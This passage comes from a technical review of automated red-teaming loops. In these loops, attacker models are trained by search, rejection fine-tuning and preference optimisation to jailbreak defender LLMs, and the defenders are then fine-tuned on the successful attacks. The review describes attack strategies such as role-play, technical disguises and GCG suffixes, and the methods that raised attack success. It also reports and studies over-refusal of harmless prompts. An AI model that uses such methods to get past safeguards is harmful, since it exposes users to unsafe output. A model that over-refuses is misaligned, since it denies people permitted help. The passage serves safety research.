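Wang and colleagues use the term "beam search" for the later steps, in which the attacker makes one revision at a time, and not for the first step with its eight samples. Their reference list includes *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag and Al-Onaizan, 2017), which describes the standard method of keeping only the highest-scoring candidates.

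The later steps have no such selection. If the attacker revises each failed prompt once, eight failed prompts produce eight new ones, leaving none to prune. If it makes one revision per goal, there is only one new candidate. "Best-of-8 sampling followed by revision based on past failures" would be a more accurate name than beam search.

TAP, which does use beam search over prompts, makes a useful comparison:

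| | TAP | Lifelong Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 4 prompts | 8 prompts |
| Revisions in later steps | 4 for each surviving prompt | 1 |
| Attempts kept for revision | The 10 with the highest ratings | All failures, as far as the paper describes |
| Use of the judge's rating | Ranks prompts, and the attacker reads it | The attacker reads it |
| Check that a prompt still fits the goal | Before the defender sees it | None described |

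Wang and colleagues' loop already produces the rating in the fourth row. One of the two judge models rates every answer from 1 to 5, and the attacker receives the rating and the reason for it with each failed attempt. The loop could rank candidates by this rating without extra calls to the judge.

Without pruning, the number of revisions has to stay small. If every failed prompt led to eight new ones, the fifth step could require 8⁵ = 32,768 prompts for a single goal.

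Wallace and colleagues found that learning from failures can be useful without a beam, but Wang and colleagues do not test this in their own loop. They compare attackers and ways of training them, but not their search with a real beam search or with plain sampling on the same budget. Their success rates on test goals come from eight samples per goal, so these rates do not measure how much the later revisions contribute.

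### What ranking would add

A beam could spend more of the budget on promising prompts. Suppose eight prompts fail with ratings of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose also that a revision succeeds 20% of the time if the original prompt was rated 3, 10% of the time if it was rated 2, and 2% of the time if it was rated 1. If the revisions succeed independently, revising each prompt once gives this chance of at least one success:

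1 − 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.98⁵ ≈ 41%

A beam with a width of 2 and a branching factor of 4 would also send eight prompts to the defender, but they would all be revisions of the prompt rated 3 and one of those rated 2:

1 − 0.8⁴ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 73%

These invented numbers are based on the assumption that the ratings predict which prompts are close to succeeding. If they don't, both searches have the same chance of success, and the beam only reduces the variety of what the attacker tries. Wang and colleagues publish no data on whether a failed prompt with a higher rating is easier to turn into a success.

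The rating scale is probably too coarse to distinguish between many failed prompts. A rating of 1 means a refusal or unreadable text, 2 means a cautious or general answer, and 3 means an answer that engages with the request without being clearly harmful. An answer needs at least a 4 to count as a success, so most failures have only three possible ratings, and many prompts would tie.

RR makes the ratings even less informative. A prompt might get past its refusal but trigger the incoherent text that Zou and colleagues trained into it. The judge would rate that answer 1, the same as an immediate refusal, so a beam might drop the prompt even though it had beaten one of RR's two defenses.

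AdvPrompter's score, which measures how likely the defender is to begin a compliant answer, could separate those two prompts, but it could also mislead the search. Prefilling forces RR to begin a harmful answer, yet the attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so a compliant opening is a poor predictor of what RR will write next. A better score would have to cover more of the answer.

### What ranking might cost in variety

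In the example with goal G, the only success came from P4. If the judge had rated P4 at 1 and several other prompts higher, a narrow beam would have dropped P4 after the first step and never found P4b. Wang and colleagues' search would keep P4 in the failure buffer, where the attacker could still learn from it.

Freitag and Al-Onaizan saw a related problem in translation, where the highest-scoring candidates often shared the same earlier words. They tried keeping no more than three candidates with the same history at each step. This changed BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by at most 0.1 points.

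That result may not apply to a training loop, which uses all the successful prompts as examples. A varied set of these prompts could teach the defender more even if the success rate stayed the same.

A limit on siblings would also combine well with ranking. A search with a beam width of 4 could revise each prompt several times and keep only the highest-rated revision of each, so four separate lines of attack would continue. It would sometimes keep a weak prompt from one line over a stronger one from another.

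## How do successful and failed attacks train the attacker?

A search can find prompts that the attacker would rarely write on its own. Fine-tuning the attacker on those prompts makes it more likely to write similar ones on the first attempt. The next search then starts with better proposals and may find even better prompts.

Paulus and colleagues call their version of this amortized optimization. Each search finds an effective prompt for one goal, and without training the next search starts from scratch. Training reuses the work of the early searches for all the later goals. AdvPrompter took about 16 hours to train on two GPUs against defenders with 7 billion parameters, after which it no longer needed to search. Earlier methods searched for at least 20 minutes per suffix, so the training took about as long as 50 of those searches.

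The saving depends on new goals resembling the training goals. With ten attempts per goal, AdvPrompter succeeded on 93.3% of its training goals and 87.5% of its test goals against Vicuna-7B. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, it succeeded on 17.6% of its training goals and 7.7% of its test goals.

Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to board games. A slow search (the expert) finds better moves than a fast neural network (the apprentice) would choose alone. The network trains to imitate those moves and then guides the next search. In a red-team loop, the attacker is the apprentice and the attack search is the expert.

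### AdvPrompter's training loop

AdvPrompter's attacker starts as the base version of Llama 2 7B and trains on 312 goals. The loop repeats these steps:

1. Run the beam search on a batch of eight goals, which produces one suffix for each goal.
2. Add each goal and its suffix to a replay buffer, which holds up to 256 examples.
3. Fine-tune the attacker on a sample from the buffer, updating its weights eight times.
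4. Move on to the next batch.

Paulus and colleagues go through the goals ten times, which requires 3,120 searches. At 5,616 evaluations per search, that makes about 17.5 million evaluations.

A replay buffer is a standard reinforcement learning tool that lets a model learn from the same example more than once. The attacker's buffer gives priority to suffixes that succeeded and to those with a low L, the loss that the search tries to reduce, so the attacker may also train on a failed suffix that came close. Because the buffer has fewer places than there are training goals, suffixes for easy goals could crowd out those for hard ones.

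Fine-tuning uses the ordinary supervised loss, with the goal x as the input and the suffix q from the search as the target output. For each sampled example, the loss is −log p_attacker(q | x). The defender does not appear in this loss, so it affects the attacker only through the suffixes the search chooses.

Paulus and colleagues derive the search and the fine-tuning from a single problem, which is to find an attacker whose own suffixes have the lowest possible L. A solution needs a suffix that is effective and that the attacker actually writes. They relax the second requirement into a penalty on suffixes that the attacker is unlikely to write:

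L(q) + λ × (−log p_attacker(q | x))

Minimizing this sum with the attacker fixed means searching for an effective suffix that the attacker could plausibly have generated. If the suffix is fixed instead, L is constant and only the penalty, which is λ times the fine-tuning loss, can change. In practice, the search applies the penalty indirectly by drawing new tokens from the attacker's probabilities.

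Early in training, this search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN did, as measured by L. Later, its suffixes matched or surpassed AutoDAN's because the trained attacker proposed better tokens.

### Why AdvPrompter does not use reinforcement learning

Training the attacker directly on L, without a search, is possible in principle but difficult. Tokens are discrete choices, so a gradient can't pass through them in the usual way. Changing one token also changes the context for every later token, which makes training unstable. Paulus and colleagues compare this to a jointed robot arm, in which turning one joint moves every segment beyond it. Fine-tuning on a finished suffix avoids this instability because the earlier tokens stay fixed while the attacker learns to predict the next one.

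Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the tokens. Paulus and colleagues tried proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used to train language models, with a reward that rose as the loss on the desired answer fell. The algorithm found a successful suffix when they trained on a single goal. On the full training set, the loss fell much less than with AdvPrompter's search, and the attack success rate did not improve.

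AdvPrompter suggests two reasons why the attacker is hard to train. The attacker chooses from about 32,000 tokens at each position, while earlier work on prompts used vocabularies of around 50 to 200. Successful suffixes are also rare, so most attempts give the attacker little to learn from. AdvPrompter's search reduces both problems by comparing many tokens at each position before the attacker trains on the result.

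This failure explains AdvPrompter's design but does not rule out training attackers with reinforcement learning. The test covered one algorithm in one setup, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization* later trained an attacker successfully with reinforcement learning.

A shortage of successes can limit AdvPrompter too. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the normal loop produced an attacker that succeeded on only 7.7% of the test goals within ten attempts. Paulus and colleagues then tried a warm start, in which they ran the search against Vicuna-13B, an easier target, and fine-tuned the attacker on the results before starting the loop against Llama 2. This raised the success rate to 46.1%. Against Vicuna-7B, where the normal loop already worked well, the warm start made little difference (85.6%, versus 87.5% without it).

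### Rejection fine-tuning in Lifelong Safety Alignment

Wang and colleagues use rejection fine-tuning, which means training a model on only those of its own outputs that passed a test. Here the test is whether the judge labelled the defender's answer unsafe. The attacker trains on the success buffer twice in each round:

1. About halfway through the search, they fine-tune the starting attacker, A, on the successes so far. This produces A′, which carries out the rest of the search.
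2. At the end, they return to A and fine-tune it on the full success buffer, including the successes that A′ found. This produces A″, the attacker for the next round.

A′ therefore influences the next round only through the prompts it contributed. Returning to A also keeps the early successes from getting extra weight, since A′ has already been trained on them.

Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning A at the end works better than fine-tuning A′ further, and they cite two tables of results. But according to their captions, the tables compare training on all the successes for each goal with training on only one. Neither table labels any result as coming from an attacker produced by fine-tuning A′ further, so they don't show that fine-tuning A is the better choice, though it may be.

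The attacker reads its failed attacks during the search, but rejection fine-tuning trains it only on the successful ones. In effect, every success has a weight of 1 in the training loss and every failure has a weight of 0, so the loop never uses failures as negative training targets.

Because the success buffer omits the failed attempts that led to each success, fine-tuning teaches the attacker to use a working strategy immediately but not how to diagnose a failure, which the later search steps require.

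### All successes, or one per goal?

Eight attempts at a goal can produce several successes. Wang and colleagues tested whether the attacker should train on all of them or on only one per goal, using three sizes of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The table shows the share of the 100 test goals at which each attacker succeeded before training and after the first round.

| Defender | Attacker | Before training | All successes | One per goal |
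|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 7B | 32% | 52% | 49% |
| RR | 14B | 63% | 78% | 66% |
| RR | 32B | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| LAT | 7B | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| LAT | 14B | 46% | 48% | 53% |
| LAT | 32B | 39% | 57% | 48% |

Attackers of every size did better against RR when trained on all successes rather than one per goal. The 14B attacker gained 12 points, but the 32B attacker gained only 2, or two goals out of 100. The results were less consistent against LAT, which none of these attackers had trained against. The 14B attacker did better with one success per goal, while the 32B attacker did clearly better with all of them.

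Using all successes also provides more training examples, so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety or quantity helped. It also gives easy goals more weight, since an easy goal with eight successes contributes eight examples and a hard goal with one success contributes only one.

Most of the improvement came early. The 32B attacker had reached 73% against RR by the midpoint, and the final update did not change that figure. The 14B attacker scored higher against RR, but Wang and colleagues chose the 32B model because its attacks transferred to LAT more reliably.

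The starting model mattered more than either choice of training data. The 7B DeepSeek model succeeded on more goals before any training (32%) than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did after a full round (8%). Rejection fine-tuning may have widened this gap, because it can reinforce only attacks the attacker can already write, and an attacker that rarely succeeds collects few examples to train on.

### Training on pairs of attacks

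A failure can also change the attacker's weights directly if the developer pairs it with a success. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to train an attacker based on Llama 3 8B. Each input gives the attacker three example prompts of the same type, and the attacker writes five new attack prompts. The defender answers each prompt five times, and a safety classifier labels the answers. A round of 5,000 inputs produces 125,000 labelled answers.

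Diao and colleagues then match a successful prompt with a failed one that the attacker wrote for the same input. They collect about 4,800 such pairs per round. This loop samples its prompts independently and does not use beam search.

The attacker learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO compares the attacker with a frozen copy from the start of the round and measures how far training has moved the two prompts apart:

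h = log [p(success) / p_old(success)] − log [p(failure) / p_old(failure)]

DPO loss = −log σ(βh)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to h. The loss falls as h rises.

The attacker improved greatly over three rounds of training. The starting attacker succeeded 54.9% of the time against the starting defender but only 3.1% of the time against the final defender. The final attacker succeeded 95.2% of the time against the starting defender and 74.0% of the time against the final one. Against Llama 3 70B Instruct, which was not used in training, the attacker's success rate rose from 6.0% to 56.7%.

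Requiring one success and one failure wastes some data. If all five prompts for an input fail, or all five succeed, they cannot form a pair.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, avoid this by ranking prompts with a continuous reward. They study a different task, in which the attacker continues an ordinary Reddit conversation and the defender, a model without chat or safety tuning, continues it further. There is no specific goal, and any unsafe continuation counts. The reward for a prompt is:

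R = α × U(answer) + ζ × U(prompt and answer) + γ × log p_defender(prompt) / length

U is the probability that a safety classifier assigns to the text being unsafe. The last term favors prompts that the defender is likely to generate. A pair can therefore consist of two failed attacks, as long as one has a higher reward.

The attacker writes two continuations of each conversation, and the defender responds to both. The reward ranks the two, and both branches then continue. Over three turns, one starting conversation gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs. Unlike a beam search, this tree keeps its weaker branches, and the weaker prompt in each training pair becomes the rejected example.

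Hardy and colleagues use a related loss called identity preference optimization (IPO):

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but more and more slowly. IPO sets a target for h and penalizes values above or below it, which limits how far the attacker can move from its old behavior. With Hardy and colleagues' β of 0.01, the target is 50.

### What each loss raises and lowers

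Suppose the attacker writes successful prompt S with probability 2% and failed prompt T with probability 10%. The table shows how some changes to these probabilities would affect each loss. Both preference methods use β = 0.25, so IPO's target for h is 2. Real prompts have far smaller probabilities, but the losses work the same way.

| Change | p(S) | p(T) | Rejection fine-tuning loss | DPO loss | IPO loss |
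|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 3.91 | 0.69 | 4.00 |
| S becomes more likely | 4% | 10% | 3.22 | 0.61 | 1.71 |
| T becomes less likely | 2% | 5% | 3.91 | 0.61 | 1.71 |
| Both become less likely | 1% | 1% | 4.61 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| S rises and T falls sharply | 20% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.27 | 6.79 |

The rejection fine-tuning loss depends only on S. Training on it may lower T indirectly, since the probabilities of all prompts must add up to 1. Both preference losses fall by the same amount whether S doubles or T halves.

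In the fourth row, the preference losses fall even though the successful prompt has become half as likely. Diao and colleagues argue that DPO raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, but the loss guarantees only a wider gap between them. The lost probability could go to prompts that are worse than either. In the last row, S has become ten times as likely, yet the IPO loss is higher than at the start because h has overshot its target.

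Preference pairs are better than rejection fine-tuning at isolating what made the difference between success and failure. If S and T begin with the same 20 tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both halves of h and cancel out, so the training signal comes only from the tokens after the prompts diverge. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces the shared opening along with the rest of S, which can make T more likely too.

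### Does learning from failures make a better attacker?

The published comparisons don't settle whether training on failed attacks as well as successful ones improves the attacker. Diao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning repeatedly shows the model correct examples and never incorrect ones. DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on the same data, but they tested only the defender.

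Hardy and colleagues found that 39.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were unsafe when the attacker was ASTPrompter, compared with 5.7% for AdvPrompter and 2.6% for an untrained attacker. They attribute part of the difference to training, describing AdvPrompter as learning only from successful attacks. However, the buffer Paulus and colleagues used to train AdvPrompter only gives successful attacks priority, and the two methods also use different rewards. AdvPrompter was also designed to add a suffix to a specific request, whereas in this test it had to continue casual conversations.

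Another baseline, trained with supervised fine-tuning, reached 7.4%. It used a public set of prompts instead of the attacker's own successes, so it doesn't show how rejection fine-tuning would have performed. A direct test would compare rejection fine-tuning on one attacker's successes with preference training on pairs drawn from the same attacker's successes and failures.

Treating failures as negative examples may also discourage useful lines of attack. In the earlier example with goal G, prompt P4 failed, but its second revision succeeded. Preference training could make the attacker less likely to produce P4, and therefore less likely to reach the successful revision. An attacker that reads its failures without training on them, as in Wang and colleagues' loop, can still build on them.

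### How the attacker's repertoire narrows

Training on successes favors strategies that already succeed often. Suppose an attacker uses strategies A, B and C against a fixed defender, and after each update it uses each strategy in proportion to its share of the latest successes.

| Strategy | Success rate | Share of attempts at first | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 71% | 85% |
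| B | 10% | 30% | 21% | 13% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 7% | 2% |

Training raises the attacker's overall success rate from 14% to 18% but makes it more dependent on strategy A. If the defender then learns to resist A completely, the trained attacker succeeds only 1.4% of the time. The original attacker would have succeeded 4% of the time, because it used strategies B and C in half of its attempts. A strategy with no successes in the sample disappears from the training data, even if it failed only by chance.

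Within a round, Wang and colleagues return to the starting attacker, which prevents two successive updates from compounding. The effect can still build up between rounds, since each round begins with the attacker that the previous one produced. Their search works against this effect by asking the attacker to revise failed strategies or invent new ones. In the first round, fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest category, at about a quarter of the successful strategies. In the second, against a defender that had trained on those attacks, they made up less than 5%, and technical language and indirect questions were the most common. The attacker had therefore kept some alternatives. These shares count only successes, so it may also have kept trying role-play and failing.

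Preference training can also reduce the variety of an attacker's prompts. Diao and colleagues warn that an attacker may settle on one strategy once it has found a few effective prompts. They report that their attacker's prompts differ from those in existing datasets, which is evidence of novelty but not much evidence of variety among the prompts themselves. The average similarity among prompts was 0.42 for the starting attacker and 0.47 for prompts pooled from all the rounds, so by this measure the pooled prompts were slightly less varied.

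Losing variety also makes repeated attempts less useful. Against Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter succeeded on 33.4% of the test goals with one suffix per goal and on 87.5% with ten. If the attacker had learned to write nearly the same suffix every time, the other nine attempts would have added very little.

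## How do successful attacks train the defender?

The defender trains on the same successful prompts as the attacker, but each one is paired with a refusal. In the example with goal G, prompt P4b goes into the defender's training data, while P0, P4 and P4a stay out because they failed.

In Lifelong Safety Alignment, Llama 3 8B Instruct writes the refusals. Wang and colleagues expected that a prompt able to beat RR would often beat other models too, so sending Llama the bare prompt might produce another harmful answer. They therefore tell Llama the attack's goal, show it the attack prompt, say that the prompt is harmful, and ask for a short refusal modelled on one example. The defender trains on only the attack prompt and the refusal, so it has to learn to refuse the disguised request without being told that it is disguised.

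Wang and colleagues mix these pairs with 20,000 questions and answers from UltraChat, a dataset of general conversations, after using a safety classifier to remove toxic questions. They also add XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts.

The paper doesn't report how many attack pairs go into the mixture. If the buffer held 2,200 successes, the rough minimum estimated earlier for the first search step, attacks would make up about 10% of the data. With 20,000 successes, they would make up about half. This difference matters because the model also has to learn when not to refuse.

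### The training objective

For attack prompts x and refusals y in the dataset D, Wang and colleagues print this objective:

printed loss = (1/|D|) Σ −p(y | x)

The usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, given earlier, takes the logarithm of that probability:

standard loss = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x)

Both losses fall as the refusals become more likely, but the printed loss would produce much smaller updates. Its gradient is the standard loss's gradient multiplied by p(y | x), the probability of the whole refusal. The defender's refusals average about 100 tokens, so if each token had a probability of 0.8, that factor would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Refusals of successful attacks start out especially unlikely, so the defender would learn almost nothing from the examples that matter most. The missing logarithm is almost certainly a misprint, since Wang and colleagues describe ordinary supervised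 fine-tuning and the defender clearly changed.

The standard loss makes the refusal more likely, but it reduces the probability of the harmful answer only as a side effect. The success buffer already contains that answer, so a developer could use it as the rejected half of a preference pair. In Diao and colleagues' tests, preference training worked much better for a defender than supervised fine-tuning.

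### Why each round starts again from the original defender

In the second round, Wang and colleagues go back to RR and fine-tune it on all the successful attacks collected so far, instead of continuing to train the defender from the first round. They do this to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

Suppose the successful attacks in the first round mostly use role-play and those in the second mostly use technical language. Fine-tuning the first-round defender on the technical prompts alone would change some of the weights it relies on to refuse role-play. The loss would not penalize this damage, because the training data would no longer contain role-play prompts.

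*LifeAlign* (2025) lists two standard kinds of remedy. Regularization limits how far training can change what the model has learned, and replay mixes old examples with new ones. Wang and colleagues use the most thorough form of replay, keeping every old successful attack in the data. They also restart training from RR, so the second-round defender has been through this fine-tuning only once. If training continued from the latest defender, the oldest attacks would get another three passes in every round, and any side effects could accumulate.

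The developer can never discard old successful attacks, because RR itself is still vulnerable to them. Each update also takes more compute as the buffer grows.

In this experiment, the second round probably added few examples. The attacker started that round by breaking only 4% of the test goals, which would correspond to about 160 of the 4,000 training goals, compared with about 2,200 in the first round. The two defenders started from the same model and so probably trained on mostly the same data. As expected, they score within about one point of each other on nine of the eleven usefulness tests.

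Wang and colleagues did not train a version that continued from the latest defender, so we don't know how much forgetting the restart prevented. They warn that more rounds could still cause catastrophic forgetting. Restarting from RR also can't prevent the loss of abilities within a single fine-tuning run.

### What happens to the attacks that failed

The attacker can revise a prompt that the defender resists, but the defender doesn't train on it. At the 9.5% success rate used earlier to account for RR's results, the first search step would produce about 3,000 successful prompts and 29,000 failed ones. Training on all of them would require more than ten times as many refusals as training on the successes alone. Attacks would also outnumber the 20,450 harmless and contrast examples, which could make the defender refuse too much.

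The main risk is that fine-tuning weakens refusals that already worked. Results on the published attacks show little sign of this. One cipher attack's success rate rose from 0% to 0.5% (one prompt out of 200) after the first round and returned to 0% after the second. The next round's search might also find any refusals the defender had lost, but there is no further search after the final defender is trained.

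A second problem is that the failure buffer contains prompts the defender resisted only by luck. Wang and colleagues sample the defender's answers at a temperature of 0.95, so the answers are fairly random, and they describe only one answer per prompt. If the defender would give a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, that prompt has a 90% chance of entering the failure buffer, even though a user could eventually get the harmful answer by resending it. Sampling several answers to each prompt would catch more of these cases, but it would multiply the number of defender queries.

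The loop also leaves answers rated 3 out of 5 uncorrected, even though the defender engaged with a harmful request in them.

### MART: training on the defender's own safe answers

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, made almost the opposite choice. Their defender learns from prompts it has already handled well.

The defender is a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on two general instruction datasets but not on safety data. The attacker starts from about 1,700 handwritten prompts and writes new ones that resemble the previous round's successful prompts. Two reward models then score each of the defender's answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. If the safety score is low, the prompt is added to the attacker's training data. If both scores are high, the prompt and answer are added to the defender's training data.

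The defender's update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers. For a prompt x and the defender's own answer a, it amounts to this:

loss = −Σ log p(a | x), for answers with safety > 0.8 and helpfulness > 0.4

These thresholds worked best in Ge and colleagues' tests. The helpfulness threshold removes many flat refusals. In one example, the defender's refusal to write an insulting tweet scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was no use for training. Another answer, which warned that tax evasion is illegal and then suggested questions about legal ways to save, scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

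Training on successful attacks can help because the attacker writes many similar prompts. A defender that handles some of them safely can learn to handle the rest safely more often. But if a type of attack always works, the defender never produces a safe answer to learn from.

Ge and colleagues faced this shortage and dealt with it in two ways. In the first round, they put a safety warning in front of the prompts, which produced more safe answers. The warning is similar to the instruction that Wang and colleagues give Llama. Ge and colleagues dropped it in later rounds because it no longer improved the answers much and tended to make them overcautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt to make it more likely that at least one would be usable.

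The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's latest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The 84.7% fall on the first set was measured by the same reward model that had selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%. They also found a fall from 12.1% to 4.9% on Anthropic's prompts, which were not used in training, so the improvement was not just a product of the reward model's preferences.

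Ge and colleagues added no new harmless data, yet the defender's helpfulness fell only 3–4% between the first round and the fourth on their own prompts and barely changed on a public benchmark. They stopped after four rounds because too few attack prompts still succeeded to supply another round of training. Wang and colleagues' loop probably ran short of new successful attacks even sooner.

In each round, MART continues training the latest defender, using only that round's prompts. It therefore has less protection against forgetting than Wang and colleagues' loop, yet its results improved on both fixed test sets in every round. The attacker writes each batch by imitating the last one, so older kinds of prompt may have kept appearing in later batches.

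### CEMMA: keeping an archive

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* describes CEMMA, a loop for models that accept images as well as text. Its evolutionary search finds attacks by changing the text but not the image. Like Wang and colleagues' loop, CEMMA trains the defender on a growing collection of successful attacks.

An attack enters the archive only if the defender's answer is both harmful and relevant to the original goal. CEMMA then rewrites the harmful answer as a refusal and uses the refusal as the desired output, so each example corrects a particular mistake. It updates the defender through supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. According to the published description, the data is 5% archived attacks and 90% harmless conversations from VLGuard, a safety dataset for image models,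 with the remaining 5% unexplained.

With 20 candidates in each of three rounds, the archive could hold at most 60 attacks. The comparison model below was fine-tuned on the original, fixed set of attacks under matched settings.

| Model and test | Original | Fixed attacks | CEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B: unsafe requests from VLGuard | 17.9% | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: unsafe requests from VLGuard | 66.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
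| LLaVA-1.5-7B: an attack type used in training | 88.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B: harmless requests refused | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

On many of the other attack types, both trained models reached 0%, so the archive could not show a benefit. It helped most on attack types where the model trained on fixed data was still vulnerable.

The harmless requests in the last row come from VLGuard, the dataset that also supplied the harmless training examples, so a low refusal rate on them is weaker evidence than it would be on unfamiliar requests. All the reported refusal rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test set has only about 40 requests.

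A further experiment added a defensive instruction to the prompt at deployment. Refusals of harmless requests rose to 20% for the original Qwen model, 40% for the model trained on fixed attacks, and 7.5% for CEMMA. Both trained models had refused 0% without the instruction, so the large difference in how easily they could be made to refuse appeared only when it was added.

| | Lifelong Safety Alignment | MART | CEMMA |
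|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the defender trains on | Successful attacks | Prompts it answered safely and helpfully | Successful attacks |
| Source of the desired answer | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The defender | The harmful answer, rewritten as a refusal |
| Harmless data | 20,000 conversations and XSTest's safe prompts | None added to the updates | 90% of the mixture |
| Attacks from earlier rounds | Kept | Not kept | Kept |
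| Starting point of each update | The original defender | The latest defender | Not stated |

### The cost in usefulness

Wang and colleagues measured the defender's accuracy on eleven standard tests before training and after each round.

| Test | RR | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.66 | 38.41 | 42.68 | +14.02 |
| TOXIGEN (detecting hate speech) | 41.70 | 50.43 | 52.55 | +10.85 |
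| OpenbookQA (common knowledge) | 34.00 | 35.20 | 35.00 | +1.00 |
| ARC Easy (reasoning) | 81.27 | 81.69 | 81.36 | +0.09 |
| Winogrande (reasoning) | 71.67 | 72.22 | 71.35 | −0.32 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 63.57 | 63.64 | 62.94 | −0.63 |
| ARC Challenge (reasoning) | 52.90 | 51.62 | 51.19 | −1.71 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 51.67 | 49.33 | 49.33 | −2.34 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 60.07 | 53.96 | 54.08 | −5.99 |
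| MBPP (programming) | 57.20 | 51.20 | 50.60 | −6.60 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 75.44 | 69.45 | 68.46 | −6.98 |
| Average | 56.20 | 56.10 | 56.32 | +0.12 |

Wang and colleagues' method maintains RR's average performance, as they conclude, but only because large gains on HumanEval and TOXIGEN offset several losses. The average of the other nine tests falls from 60.9 to 58.3. The model would be noticeably worse for someone who uses it for math or for detailed instructions.

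The gains are also hard to interpret. HumanEval and MBPP both test the ability to write short programs, yet one score rose by 14 points while the other fell by nearly 7. The training may have changed how the model formats its code more than how well it programs. Better detection of hate speech could be a by-product of safety training, and it does little to help users with tasks such as algebra.

Almost all the losses appear in the first round. We can't tell whether the refusals or the 20,000 conversations caused them, because Wang and colleagues did not train a control model on the conversations alone.

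### Over-refusal, and why XSTest can't measure it here

None of these tests shows whether the defender now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, violence in video games and questions about history. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues then made unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person.

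Llama 2 70B Chat, with the default instructions from its 2023 release, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed something violent in a safe context such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole request. They suggest that a word like "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe prompts during safety training.

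The refusals may add to the problem. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that training on repetitive safety data with standard refusals often makes models refuse harmless requests. On their measure of variety in pairs of neighboring words, safety data scored about 0.048 and general instruction data about 0.205. Wang and colleagues' refusals could easily be repetitive too, since one model wrote them all from the same instruction and example.

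Röttger and colleagues propose training on contrasting examples as a possible remedy, so adding XSTest to the defender's data is reasonable. But XSTest is then no longer a clean test, because the defender could score well by memorizing the prompts. Even a comparison with the starting model would be unreliable, since Wang and colleagues say that Zou and colleagues had also trained with XSTest. Wang and colleagues report no other test of over-refusal.

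XSTest also covers only a small part of what this defender needs to learn. Its prompts are short, simple questions in English, whereas many of the attacks in the loop wrap a request in a story or a technical project. The harmless counterpart of such an attack is a chemistry question from a real student, and XSTest has few prompts like that. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove general strength, even for a model that has never seen the prompts.

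### Learning the disguise instead of the goal

Suppose an attack consists of disguise F and harmful goal G. The defender's training data pairs "F + G" with a refusal and includes ordinary conversations with normal answers. At least two rules would fit this data perfectly:

| Prompt | In the training data? | Correct response | Rule 1: refuse disguise F | Rule 2: refuse harmful goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
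| F + G | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ordinary conversation | Yes | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| F + harmless goal H | No | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| New disguise E + G | No | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

Refusing disguise F and refusing the harmful goal G give the same loss, so training alone does not favor the right rule, which is to refuse G. If F is a long technical introduction, it may be much easier to detect than a harmful goal hidden inside it. A defender that learns to refuse F will turn away honest users who happen to write that way and will still answer G in a different disguise, E. A developer who measured only attack success with disguise F would see neither mistake.

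Adding "F + H" with a helpful answer would directly rule out the first rule. The UltraChat conversations rule it out only if some of them happen to resemble F. XSTest rules out similar rules about individual words, but rarely about whole disguises.

Variety among the attacks helps too. If the successful prompts use hundreds of different disguises, the defender has a harder time learning to recognize each one, and the harmful goal is the main thing the prompts share. A search that fills its beam with revisions of one prompt instead gives the defender a single disguise repeated across many goals.

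One of Ge and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern. They replaced their attacker with GCG, a gradient-guided search that adds an ungrammatical suffix to a harmful request. The suffixes were the most effective attack in the first round, but they lost much of their effect once the defender had trained against them. That defender improved much less on ordinary harmful prompts. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model can easily learn to spot the suffixes because they are very unusual and consistently appear at the end of the prompt.

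## Does the defender become robust, or only resistant to this search?
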